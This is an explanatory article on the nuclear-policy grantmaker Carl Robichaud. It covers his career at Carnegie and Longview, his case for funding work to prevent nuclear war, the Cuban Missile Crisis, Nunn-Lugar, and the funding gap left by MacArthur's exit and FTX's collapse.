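# Carl Robichaud on nuclear risk philanthropy and the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons

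## Who is Carl Robichaud, and what does a nuclear grantmaker do?

Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons policy programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants. Before that he led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York. The foundation grants over $30 million a year to strengthen international peace and security, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Carl Robichaud*. In both posts his job has been to decide which researchers, think tanks and unofficial diplomats should get private money for work that might make nuclear war less likely.

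Private donors can play a part in nuclear policy even though governments own the weapons, classify the plans and make the decisions. In a 2014 interview, Robichaud said that each government looks at nuclear questions from its own national position and can misjudge the effects of its actions, while analysts with independent money are freer to look at all sides together. His remarks are summarised in the interviewer's wording in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014). Donors can also have influence because a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers shapes nuclear policy, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, so one usable proposal or one well-trained adviser can have a large effect. But a small circle can also easily close itself off, and its members may see no reason to listen to outsiders.

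### The terms of the trade

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if a country has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This capability is hard to build. Robichaud explained in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons* (2024) that a state needs a system in which its weapons go off whenever the leadership authorises them and never otherwise, while an adversary may be looking for ways to destroy them first.

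That system is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit or withhold launch orders. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Missile defence is a standard example of how a state can upset it. A country that expects to shoot down any of its rival's missiles that survive its own attack may think it would gain by attacking first, and a rival that sees this has a reason to build more missiles.

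Track 2 dialogue is talks between non-officials from different countries, and Track 1.5 dialogue includes both officials and non-officials. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide where money and careers do the most good. Many of Robichaud's public talks since 2020 have been to EA audiences.

### From Wesleyan to Longview

Robichaud traces his interest in nuclear issues to a course he happened to take with the writer Jonathan Schell at Wesleyan University. In his 2020 EA Global talk, *Facing the risk of nuclear war in the 21st century*, he recalled that the issues struck him as incredibly important and that his peers paid them surprisingly little attention.

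He then coordinated arms control and disarmament programmes at the Global Security Institute before taking a master's degree in public policy and international affairs at Princeton. He next worked at The Century Foundation, a think tank. There he wrote on nonproliferation and counterterrorism and directed a programme called Afghanistan Watch, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Carl Robichaud*, a biographical note from his Carnegie years. He also co-edited *Breaking the Nuclear Impasse* (2007), a book on new ways to deal with weapons threats.

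Carnegie hired him in 2008. He left in July 2021, according to *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global* (2021), the transcript of a London session where he appeared as an adviser to Longview. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Carl Robichaud*, he announced that he would move to Longview full-time in September 2022 to co-lead its nuclear grantmaking. He was still a co-lead in early 2024 and has since become programme director. He and Matthew Gentzel manage Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, a pooled fund for this work.

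He has spoken publicly much more than he has published. The 2020 talk went from the Cuban Missile Crisis to the case for working on nuclear risk, and the 2021 session covered alternatives to deterrence and the departure of funders. In 2022 he spoke at EA Global again and appeared on Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, which runs to nearly four hours and covers Ukraine, nonproliferation treaties, near-misses and philanthropy. Three podcasts followed in the summer of 2023. Within Reason's *Carl Robichaud*, released on 30 July, was about whether there will be a nuclear war. On 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, the journalist Garrison Lovely released Obsolete's *Carl Robichaud on Oppenheimer*, about the film and the history behind it. Episode 330 of Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, on the risk of nuclear war, came out the same month. The Clearer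 Thinking episode of 3 February 2024 covered luck and the spread of nuclear weapons, and a conversation for the Future of Life Institute podcast covered the new arms race and time pressure in nuclear decisions.

### What Carnegie paid for

Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project interviewed Robichaud in October 2014 while investigating nuclear policy as a possible area for funding. Carnegie was then spending about $10 million a year on nuclear issues. The money went to policy research, Track 2 talks on Iran and North Korea, and training younger experts.

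The research grants were often narrow. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used Carnegie money to study whether the United States and Russia could both take weapons off high alert without making either country less secure. It ran workshops and worked through scenarios for how relations between the two might develop. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences was studying insider threats, because virtually all of the most serious thefts or diversions of nuclear material had involved an insider, and it brought in people who knew the problem from other fields. Carnegie also paid for historical research. Robichaud told his 2020 audience that one grantee, the National Security Archive, had gathered first-hand recollections of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Together with newly opened Soviet archives, this work revealed that 158 Soviet nuclear warheads were already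 in Cuba while President Kennedy's advisers were urging an attack.

Carnegie also paid for workshops to bring together the centres of excellence for nuclear security in China, Japan and South Korea, which had not communicated with one another until shortly before the interview. According to the notes, the main purpose was to help experts in different countries get to know one another and share information, and improving how the centres were run was secondary. Track 2 dialogue in the strict sense can be more closely tied to a negotiation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger and grant makers need to pay attention* describes back-channel talks over dinners in Geneva during the 2015 negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme. Private foundations paid for these talks, which, according to the article, helped bring the parties closer to a deal.

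Some of the money was for experiments. In 2015 Carnegie and four other funders launched N Square, which Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Carl Robichaud* (2015) describes as a cross between an ideas lab and a venture fund. Robichaud wanted to bring nuclear specialists together with people who understood crowdsourcing or big data, to explore whether commercial satellite images could help verify agreements, or whether virtual reality could train inspectors who might get only one pass at a facility.

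Carnegie did not fund direct political advocacy, and its charter made research abroad difficult to fund. Robichaud thought the field was short of both. He said Ploughshares Fund, a smaller grantmaker, was the only one of the main foundations that supported advocacy, which left the field strong in research but fairly weak at pressing policymakers. He saw the campaign for New START, the 2010 treaty that limited deployed American and Russian warheads, as a model, because foundations had helped educate the public and win bipartisan support. He believed campaigns do better with a clear and achievable goal, and that efforts to abolish nuclear weapons had struggled because their goal seemed abstract and out of reach.

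He also raised the main objection to the argument for advocacy. President Obama wanted fewer weapons on lower alert, but this required Russian agreement, and no American campaign was going to persuade Vladimir Putin. So the argument is strongest where the United States can act alone, for example in deciding whether to buy a new generation of submarines and bombers. That decision was attracting little public interest in 2014.

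Research abroad posed a similar difficulty. Robichaud thought it might yield larger returns, and he judged South Asia the most likely place for a nuclear war. But he advised new funders not to begin overseas, because countries such as India, Russia and China had little tradition of independent security research and some of them resented outside meddling. There were ways around this. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, brought young Indian and Pakistani scholars to the United States on fellowships and encouraged them to work together. Still, judging from the 2014 notes, Carnegie's rules determined what its nuclear money could do as much as any estimate of where the danger lay.

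### The example of Nunn-Lugar

In 2014, Robichaud listed four cases in which philanthropy had influenced nuclear policy. Two were New START and public opposition to the arms race of the 1980s. The third was the development of deterrence theory at universities and think tanks between the 1950s and the 1970s, though he now regards reliance on deterrence as extremely risky. The fourth, the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, is the one he cites repeatedly to show that grants can work.

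The programme is named after two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons and materials were spread across several new and nearly bankrupt states. Robichaud says the response began outside government, with the MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford foundations paying for research and pilot projects on securing this material. Nunn then helped to get a bill through Congress, and from then on the US government paid to secure and clean up the material. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, similarly credits a Carnegie investment and scholarship at Harvard with creating the concept, and says that it led to the dismantling of more than 13,000 warheads and almost 1,500 missiles. For comparison, New START capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550.

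Nobody seriously disputes that this was worth doing, but it is harder to know what would have happened without the foundations. In 2014 Robichaud said the programme would have come much later, if at all. By 2020 he had gone further, saying it "probably never would have happened" without the early studies and pilot projects.

The order of events supports his account. If the research came first and the law adopted its central idea, the foundations very likely affected both the law's timing and design. Timing mattered a good deal because the material was presumably most exposed in the first chaotic years, and even a delay of two or three years could have been dangerous.

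"Never" is much harder to defend. The danger of loose warheads in a collapsing superpower was obvious enough that the government could have noticed it without a foundation's help. Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee at the time and had his own staff and his own reasons to act. It seems likely that some American programme to secure the weapons would have existed anyway, though perhaps a slower or clumsier one. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Nunn also sat on Carnegie's board, but the notes don't include dates, and if he joined after the law passed, his seat can't help explain how it came about. The witnesses also have ties to Carnegie or Nunn. Robichaud worked for Carnegie when he made both statements, and Nunn co-founded the organisation that Rohlfing runs.

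Nunn-Lugar is also an imperfect guide to what grants can do now. Robichaud calls the programme one of the best investments ever made in national security, dollar for dollar, but most of the money came from the government. To judge how good the grants were, one would need to know what they cost, and also the cost of the many other grants from those decades that led nowhere in particular. The conditions were unusual too, with an emergency that everyone could see, a powerful senator who wanted a plan, and a government in Moscow willing to accept American help. The example shows that foundation research can matter a great deal when an opening appears, but not how often a donor should expect one.

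### Why the grants are hard to judge

Nuclear grants are harder to evaluate than vaccine funding, whose effects can be measured in deaths. Robichaud said in London in 2021 that nuclear grants will never show up as a fall in maternal mortality. He thought that cutting the risk of nuclear war by one percent would be a phenomenal contribution, and that a decade of grants by the MacArthur Foundation, which was then leaving the field, had "perhaps" achieved that.

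He needed the "perhaps" because a donor cannot tell from events whether the money worked. Rohlfing's personal estimate is that the chance of a global nuclear catastrophe is about 0.5 percent a year. Grants that cut this risk by one percent of its value would lower it to 0.495 percent and lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe from 200 years to 202. A century of peace or a war next year would be consistent with either level of risk.

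That leaves indirect evidence, which is hard to attribute to particular grants. The Wilson Center's *Interview with Carl Robichaud* (2024) is a catalogue entry for a conversation of 7 March 2023. According to its summary, which a language model wrote and a staff member reviewed, he says this is difficult because grants affect policy and security indirectly. Michal Onderco, a political scientist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, drew on that interview and more than 40 others for *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2025), a paper on what outside groups achieve. He reports that Robichaud judges a grant partly by its potential to bring about real-world change. That is a sensible test for choosing grants, but it is less helpful for evaluating them afterwards, because failed grants also had potential when they were made.

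Onderco concludes that civil society has "not really" directly reduced the risk of nuclear use, though it has done better at building networks and bringing new people and ideas into the debate. In the study, several funders said they were frustrated at failing to shift policy but satisfied with these other results. Their satisfaction calls for some caution, because Carnegie paid for the study and the evidence is what people in the field think of their own work. Formal evaluations have a similar weakness. The MacArthur Foundation's review of its final round of nuclear grants, for example, drew mainly on 62 interviews.

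Robichaud responded in 2021 by arguing for what he called "modest and patient philanthropy". He thought relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing were too tense for much arms control, so donors should pay for people and ideas now and have them ready when politics changed. Rohlfing, on the same stage, was more hopeful about near-term progress, and Robichaud conceded that he should not overstate the pessimism. Nunn-Lugar fits his argument well, since the studies came before the politicians needed them. The argument's weakness is that a patient funder can always say the moment has not yet come. Donors can still check some things in the meantime, such as whether the people a foundation trained went into government and whether any official used the proposals it paid for.

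## Why does he think effective altruists should work on preventing nuclear war?

Robichaud made his fullest case for effective altruists to work on preventing nuclear war in his 2020 EA Global talk. He argued that the danger is greater than most people assume, that very little private money goes into reducing it, and that a few well-placed people could do a lot about it. He has qualified several parts of this case in later interviews.

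### What he takes from Cuba

Robichaud began with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when American analysts found that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that could hit Washington within minutes. He said President Kennedy's advisers were nearly united in wanting air strikes or an invasion, but that overstates their agreement. An attack had plenty of support, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a blockade early on and the advisers split. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and 13 days into the crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

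Nobody in the room knew how many nuclear weapons an invading force would have faced. Robichaud said that about 90 to 100 of the 158 Soviet warheads already on the island were ready for use. These included a dozen for short-range rockets and 80 for cruise missiles, and the Soviets had positioned them to use against the American base at Guantanamo and any troops landing on the beaches.

The blockade was also dangerous. Soviet submarines near the line each carried a nuclear torpedo, and American destroyers dropped depth charges to force them to the surface. Robichaud says the captain of submarine B-59, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and ordered the torpedo fired. The political officer agreed. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused, and the submarine did not fire.

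This is the most famous part of the story and the least certain. It comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, who made it public about forty years later. In Orlov's version, Savitsky lost his temper and told the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. This is quite different from one man overruling two in a vote. In Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired their guns close by, which a captain could easily have taken for an attack. Some submariners from the same mission doubted Orlov's story. The Americans were also using practice charges as signals, though the crew may not have known that. The submarine certainly carried a nuclear torpedo, but it is still unclear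 how close Savitsky came to firing it.

Robichaud has become more careful about this himself. He retold the story on Hear This Idea in 2022 but warned that people may exaggerate or play down near misses for political reasons. He said he wasn't sure how strong the archival evidence on Arkhipov was, because it seemed to rest on the participants' memories. He also said firing the torpedo might or might not have led to a wider war. His argument doesn't depend on B-59, since the evidence for the warheads on the island is much better.

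He drew three lessons from the crisis. First, leaders in a future crisis will have to make enormous decisions very quickly, which people do badly. Second, they will be wrong about important facts, as Kennedy's advisers were. Third, the danger comes from how deterrence works. Each side tries to get its way by showing that it is willing to run a greater risk of war than the other, so high-stakes decisions under duress are "not a bug in the system". He added that newer technology, including cyberattacks, very accurate conventional missiles and AI, will probably make all this worse.

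From the last lesson, he concluded that the risk is "essentially irreducible" for as long as countries depend on nuclear weapons. That claim is probably stronger than he needs, because a country that can retaliate after any attack, and wants only to prevent one, has little reason to push a crisis towards the brink. He made a similar point on Clearer Thinking in 2024, saying that the pressure to decide within minutes is partly self-imposed, because the United States and Russia could each absorb a first strike and reply later. He suggested scrapping America's land-based long-range missiles, which add to the pressure to respond quickly, and relying on submarines that an enemy can't find. If that is right, policy could remove a good deal of the risk. This helps his case, since donors would have nothing useful to fund if the risk were truly irreducible.

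### Why this cause?

The first reason is the scale of the harm. Robichaud cites estimates that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union around 1963 would have killed 300 to 500 million people in the first couple of days, not counting fires or climate effects.

His second reason is that the problem is neglected. In 2020 he estimated that philanthropists spent under $50 million a year on nuclear weapons issues, and pointed out that Jeff Bezos had just promised $10 billion for climate change. Governments spend far more. Rohlfing estimated that the United States alone spends about $3 billion a year on reducing nuclear risks, at least sixty times the philanthropic total. Robichaud answers that government money goes overwhelmingly to the weapons themselves, and that much of the rest goes to stopping terrorists and new countries from getting them. He thinks this work is worthwhile but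 doesn't address the central problem, which is war between countries that already have large arsenals. In the talk, he mentioned that some defenders of deterrence would count the weapons budget as spending on prevention too, and that others reply that this is circular, because without nuclear weapons there would be no nuclear war to prevent.

He also argued that the threat is tangible and that policymakers already take it seriously, whereas it was harder to make the case for worrying about climate change, biotechnology or advanced AI. That comparison is now out of date, at least for AI, which heads of government discuss routinely. Familiarity is also a drawback, because officials who have thought about nuclear weapons for decades have settled opinions, and Robichaud himself said that part of the problem is that "what we know is wrong".

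His last reason is that nuclear policy depends on only a few dozen people, by his count. For the United States he listed the president, the defence secretary, the joint chiefs, and a few members of the National Security Council and Congress. A decision from 1991 partly supports this. President George H. W. Bush removed tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield, from all American surface ships. Robichaud said on Hear This Idea that this was the single biggest reduction in deployed warheads. But he also said that Bush acted with very little outside input, which weakens the example as a case for funding outsiders.

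### What became of his proposals

In 2020, Robichaud named three practical steps: a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a joint pledge not to launch cyberattacks on command systems, and an extension of New START. He said that none was radical and that governments could easily adopt them when circumstances changed.

Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the extension in early 2021, for the five years that the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the two largest arsenals. By Robichaud's reasoning, the loss of the caps may matter less than it seems. He said in the same talk that the number of deployed weapons doesn't determine the chance of war, and that doctrine, war plans and safeguards are better guides to that risk. Losing the treaty's inspections and data exchanges may be more serious.

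No first use has fared worse. Robichaud thought the policy, which an American president could adopt alone, would do a great deal of good. Biden had favoured a milder version, under which the only purpose of nuclear weapons would be to deter or respond to a nuclear attack, but his administration's 2022 review rejected both. The Pentagon is now planning guidance that gives more weight to tactical weapons and options for limited nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). These changes are far from no first use, but they have some benefit from Robichaud's point of view because they could help avoid a race in long-range weapons with Russia and China.

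There is no public sign of the cyber pledge. Such a pledge would be hard to enforce, because a country that finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. Robichaud said in the talk that the United States, Russia and China regularly break into one another's supposedly secure networks.

He had expected some of this, and told his audience that he might be overestimating how tractable the problem was. President Obama had come to office wanting sensible changes, and the bureaucracy had largely blocked them. Reform also depended on other nuclear-armed countries, and no organised group of voters was demanding it. A year later, on stage with Rohlfing, he saw better prospects in confidence-building measures and technical fixes than in treaties. By 2024 the measures he favoured included safety reviews of every country's weapons, open lines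 of communication with Moscow and Beijing, and an American offer not to join an arms race if the others held back. He also opposed missiles whose target or type of warhead an adversary can't identify in flight.

The record since 2020 supports his doubts more than his hopes, and the best evidence for his hopes is older. By his count, 29 countries have explored nuclear weapons and 19 had fairly serious programmes, yet only nine have the weapons today. He credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressure from the superpowers on their allies. That shows nuclear policy can work over decades, but governments were mostly responsible, and they were asking other countries to give something up, which is easier than getting governments to restrain themselves.

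### Do nuclear weapons keep the peace?

Robichaud takes seriously the concern that if nuclear weapons have prevented another world war, reducing reliance on them could do harm. He accepts that leaders become more cautious when they face annihilation, which is the core of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful. But he objects that leaders miscalculate and machines fail, so each new nuclear power adds chances for a mistake. He also thinks it is unclear whether the weapons prevented another world war, since both sides in the Cold War were exhausted after 1945 and each expected its own system to win in the long run.

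On Clearer Thinking, he proposed judging nuclear weapons by their expected effects rather than by what actually happened. Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Assuming the lower figure and a war that would have killed 300 million people, the crisis alone accounts for 100 million expected deaths. That is more than the Second World War killed, so even if the weapons had certainly prevented another such war, that wouldn't make up for the risk.

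But this depends heavily on the one in three figure. Robichaud suspects that if history ran again many times, the most common outcome would be a small use of nuclear weapons that didn't escalate, so a one in three chance of some nuclear use implies a much smaller chance of the full catastrophe. His host, Spencer Greenberg, tried 5 percent for that chance, which gives 15 million expected deaths. If another world war would have killed 70 million people, about a one in five chance that the weapons prevented it would offset the expected deaths from that crisis. There were also other crises to count, and nobody knows either probability well. So the calculation can't settle whether the weapons were worth having, though it does show that the long peace isn't proof that they were.

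Robichaud still sees abolition as the long-term answer. He calls it the only way to bring the risk to zero, but he doesn't think it is close. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so a disarmed world would resemble 1944, when leading physicists knew that a bomb was possible. His nearer goal is a world in which countries keep nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons and stop using them to make threats. He also says that the best way to avoid nuclear war is to avoid war between major powers.

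### How much is one percent worth?

Robichaud doesn't give his own estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war in these talks and interviews. In 2022 he said the risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine but was still low, and in 2024 he said it was perhaps the highest since the Cold War. These statements are compatible with each other and with his warning that the world can't keep rolling the dice, because a small yearly risk becomes a large one over enough years.

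Rohlfing estimated the risk at 0.5 percent a year and said this means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over the 79 years then left in the century. She seems to have multiplied 0.5 by 79. The correct method is to multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each year. Since 0.995 to the power of 79 is about 0.67, the chance of catastrophe is about 33 percent, which is still high.

Robichaud's remark that a one percent cut would be a phenomenal contribution makes sense on these figures. If he meant one percent of the existing risk, and the cut lasted for all 79 years, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 0.27 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill 300 million people, that cut would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. A cut that lasted only ten years would save about 140,000. If achieving that ten-year cut took all of the field's philanthropic spending for a decade,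 at $50 million a year, each life saved would cost about $3,500, similar to what the best global health charities achieve.

The calculation's weak point is the one percent figure, which nobody has measured. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, saving each life would cost $35,000. The calculation also assumes the risk is the same every year, while Robichaud thinks nuclear use out of the blue is very unlikely and the risk is concentrated in wars and crises. Grants that make no difference in a crisis may therefore achieve almost nothing, and a few that do could be worth far more than the average.

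He also made a factual mistake in the 2021 session. When asked whether the danger was as great as in 1962, he said there were now "a lot more nuclear weapons", with more destructive power. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 29,000 warheads in 1962 and about 13,000 in 2021. Total explosive power has fallen even further. He would have been right about the threat to the United States, because in 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet soil, and Russia now deploys about 1,500 long-range warheads. But his wider claim that a war in 1962 would have been less destructive is hard to reconcile with his own figure of 300 to 500 million dead.

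### What if it would not end humanity?

Many effective altruists give special weight to extinction, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. In 2020 Robichaud left open whether nuclear war would cause extinction, and said that it was bad enough either way. On Clearer Thinking he called extinction "implausible" outside the most extreme versions of nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. He thinks the basic mechanism is sound, but that the severity depends on how much soot rises, how high it rises and how long it stays up. He also worries that survivors would be on a worse path, and that more nuclear wars would follow the first.

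This concession barely weakens his case for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, but it weakens it a lot for a strict longtermist. If one nuclear catastrophe in a thousand led to extinction, Rohlfing's 33 percent would become a 0.03 percent chance of extinction by the end of the century. A donor who believed that AI or engineered pandemics were many times more dangerous would then have good reason to start with those risks. The possibility of lasting damage to civilisation narrows the gap, but it is very hard to say by how much.

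Robichaud hasn't tried to prove that nuclear work beats these alternatives. In 2020 he claimed only that donors "could do worse". On Hear This Idea he praised effective altruists' work on pandemics and said biosecurity needed more money. He thought AI's range of possible harm was much wider than nuclear war's, which made AI more concerning in some ways.

His case is stronger when the question is what an additional dollar would do. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations that includes Longview Philanthropy, received nearly 500 applications in its first joint call. According to Longview, it awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in promising proposals. The funders decided what counted as promising, and many of the rejected projects may have been much weaker than the winners. Even so, a new donor could probably find a reasonable project to fund without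 much searching. Whether funding it would do more good than the next grant in biosecurity or AI safety depends mostly on how much weight the donor gives to extinction and how much nuclear grants reduce the risk.

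## How large is the funding gap, and how has he tried to fill it?

The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of nuclear policy work until it decided to leave the field. Estimates of the funding lost range from $15 million to $38 million a year. The lower end is probably closer for a typical year, and is still a lot of money for such a small field.

### Counting the money

In 2014 Robichaud gave Open Philanthropy rough figures for the main funders: about $10 million a year each from Carnegie and MacArthur, and $4 million to $5 million from Ploughshares Fund. These add up to about $25 million, not counting the Stanton Foundation, which paid for fellowships and academic chairs, and a few smaller donors. NTI had a budget of about $18 million, but it spent most of that on its own work and no longer made grants. Including NTI's budget would raise the total by more than 70 percent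 and probably count some money twice, because NTI received grants from MacArthur.

His later estimates, which cover the whole field, were less than $50 million a year in 2020 and about $50 million in 2022. He told Hear This Idea in 2022 that the number came from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors that tracks these grants. He added that climate philanthropy, at about $10 billion, was 20 times as large, but by his own figures it was 200 times as large.

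Rohlfing gave a much higher figure in London in 2021, saying that civil society groups had been getting roughly $85 million a year and that, by MacArthur's analysis, its exit would cut this by 45 percent. Longview Philanthropy quoted two differing estimates when it announced its nuclear programme in 2022. One came from ORS Impact, the firm that evaluated MacArthur's programme, and the other from an index of peace and security grants. Alexandra Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used the funders group's data and averaged MacArthur's grants from 2014 to 2020.

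| Estimate | Total before the exit | MacArthur's share | Left without MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohlfing | $85 million | 45% | $47 million |
| ORS Impact, cited by Longview Philanthropy | $81 million | 45% | $45 million |
| 2018 index, cited by Longview Philanthropy | $51.9 million | 54% | $24 million |
| Toma | $47 million | 32% | $32 million |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of years. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from the funders group's Peace and Security Funding Map. They rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $72.9 million in 2017 and $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Foundations often pay for several years of work with one grant. If the map counts the whole grant in the year it was awarded, a few big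 grants can raise that year's total and leave the next year's low. The 2018 total is close to Rohlfing's, while the average over all six years is about $52 million.

The estimates may also count different grants. The index and the map are closely related, but the index total for 2018 is $51.9 million and the map's is $83.7 million. The map may include grants that the index missed, or the index may have been published in 2018 but covered an earlier year.

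The 2021 total is the latest of these, and it may have been incomplete because foundations report their grants late. It is also a poor measure of the effect of MacArthur's exit, because the foundation was still spending. MacArthur had set aside about $30 million for a final three-year round, and 28 organisations received $21.3 million of this, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The map's totals had started to fall well before that money ran out.

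The version that circulated among effective altruists, a fall from about $50 million to $30 million a year, is a reasonable summary. It roughly matches Toma's figures, and the $30 million fits Longview Philanthropy's claim that nuclear issues get about 0.005% of philanthropy, if that means American giving of around $550 billion a year. Longview also claims on the same page that the exit cut the field's funding in half, which is near the top of the range. Toma's data suggest a cut of about a third.

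The loss also hurt some groups more than others. Toma found that MacArthur had supported some of the field's biggest organisations, but also groups with few other major funders. NTI spent $19.5 million in 2022 on revenue of $14 million, but it had net assets of $79 million, enough to cover that deficit for about 14 years if it could spend them freely. A small group that had relied on MacArthur could have had to close within months.

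### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur had funded nuclear work for about 40 years. Towards the end it concentrated on a "big bet" on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. According to Robichaud, the board pushed the staff to choose an extraordinarily bold goal with a deadline, and they set out to minimise and eliminate this material within ten years. He said this was never going to happen, because some countries want the material and won't give it up. The timing was also poor. In 2018 President Trump pulled out of the nuclear agreement that had limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

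The evaluators found that MacArthur's grants had made a significant difference, but they couldn't see clearly how the work would achieve the goal. The foundation left the field rather than choose a more modest goal. Robichaud told his London audience not to read the exit as a repudiation of the foundation's grantmaking. A year later he said the programme had ended because it didn't fit the board's framework, not because it wasn't working. Rohlfing pointed out that the decision coincided with a change of leadership and that the foundation was moving money towards climate and social justice. She also blamed her own field for describing nuclear risk in language that ordinary people couldn't follow.

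Michael Krepon argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur had set itself the wrong test. Krepon co-founded the Stimson Center, which MacArthur had supported. He thought big problems need patient management, and noted that the foundation's new bet, on eradicating homelessness, wouldn't make that problem disappear either. This seems right, but he went too far when he counted every year without a nuclear war as a success for the grants, because by that standard no grant could fail until a war had started.

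A minority of experts thought the foundation had kept funding work that wasn't succeeding and had arguably been right to stop. They thought a little "creative destruction" might even help, because the field would lose some talented people and institutional momentum but make room for new ideas. However, several of the experts who wanted donors to step in worked for organisations that depended on such donors, so the balance of opinion is weak evidence.

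Defenders of the field reply that the disappointing results concerned one strategy, the bet on fissile material. The evaluators warned against treating their findings as a verdict on the wider field or on the grantees' work in general. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MacArthur's experience proves that nuclear grants don't work. But Robichaud relies quite heavily on the evaluators' favourable remarks, and if the evaluators didn't set out to assess the field, those remarks can't show that the rest of it was working well.

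He also agrees with part of the case for creative destruction. On Hear This Idea he said that large parts of the field were still working on terrorism and the spread of weapons to new countries, and had lost sight of war between the states with the biggest arsenals. Longview said in its announcement that the contraction made it a good time to refocus the field. Toma wrote more bluntly that some funders keep favourite organisations on "philanthropic life-support" when a merger or an orderly closure might be better. So the disagreement is about whether the field had to lose a third of its money before it would change.

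### Why so few donors stepped in

Robichaud thinks most philanthropists don't know how bad the situation is. Some assume the problem ended with the Cold War, and others believe nothing can be done about it. Those who do fund the work have trouble defending it to a board. A foundation can easily take credit for starting something new or speeding up a good trend. But when a trend is bad, the foundation's grants may only slow the decline, so its trustees see a more dangerous world after ten years of spending.

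In London he described how low awareness and low funding reinforce each other. Because few people know about the danger, the groups working on it have little political influence. An issue without influence attracts little money, and without money people have little reason to join the field and make the danger better known. He thought it would take a jolt to reverse this cycle, after which visible progress could draw in more people and help awareness and funding grow together.

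The jolt came a few months later, when Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. *Oppenheimer* reached a huge audience the following year. Yet funding doesn't seem to have risen with public attention. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) still described support for nuclear policy research as having dwindled in recent years. Funding might have fallen further without the war, so this doesn't refute Robichaud's account, but it suggests that a lack of awareness is not the main obstacle. People can be frightened of nuclear war without knowing whom to fund or being confident that the money would help.

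### Longview's missing $10 million

MacArthur's exit prompted Longview to begin considering nuclear grants in December 2021. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organisation with good contacts among American security officials. Most of the money was for developing and promoting policies on which weapons to buy and how to deploy them, to make a conflict less likely to become a nuclear war. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship for new staff and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons.

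The programme had no fixed budget. Longview Philanthropy expected to be able to grant $10 million if Robichaud and his future co-lead could find or create enough good opportunities, and it was open to granting much more if early work justified it. In June 2022 Toma used this figure to predict that the field would be short by only about $5 million a year after 2023, which is MacArthur's average of $15 million minus Longview's $10 million.

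But the $10 million was supposed to come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Robichaud joined Longview full-time in September 2022, and FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy, the other obvious funder, raised its bar for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. Longview was left with about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023, a twentieth of what it had planned and less than a third of its own first grant. By Toma's method, the gap was now about $14.5 million.

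Within about two years, the field lost its largest funder and then most of the money that was meant to replace it. Each loss resulted from a single donor's decisions or misfortunes. A pooled fund with many contributors should be safer, which is one practical argument for the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Robichaud manages the fund with Matthew Gentzel, who worked at OpenAI, the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and whose technical background complements Robichaud's years in grantmaking.

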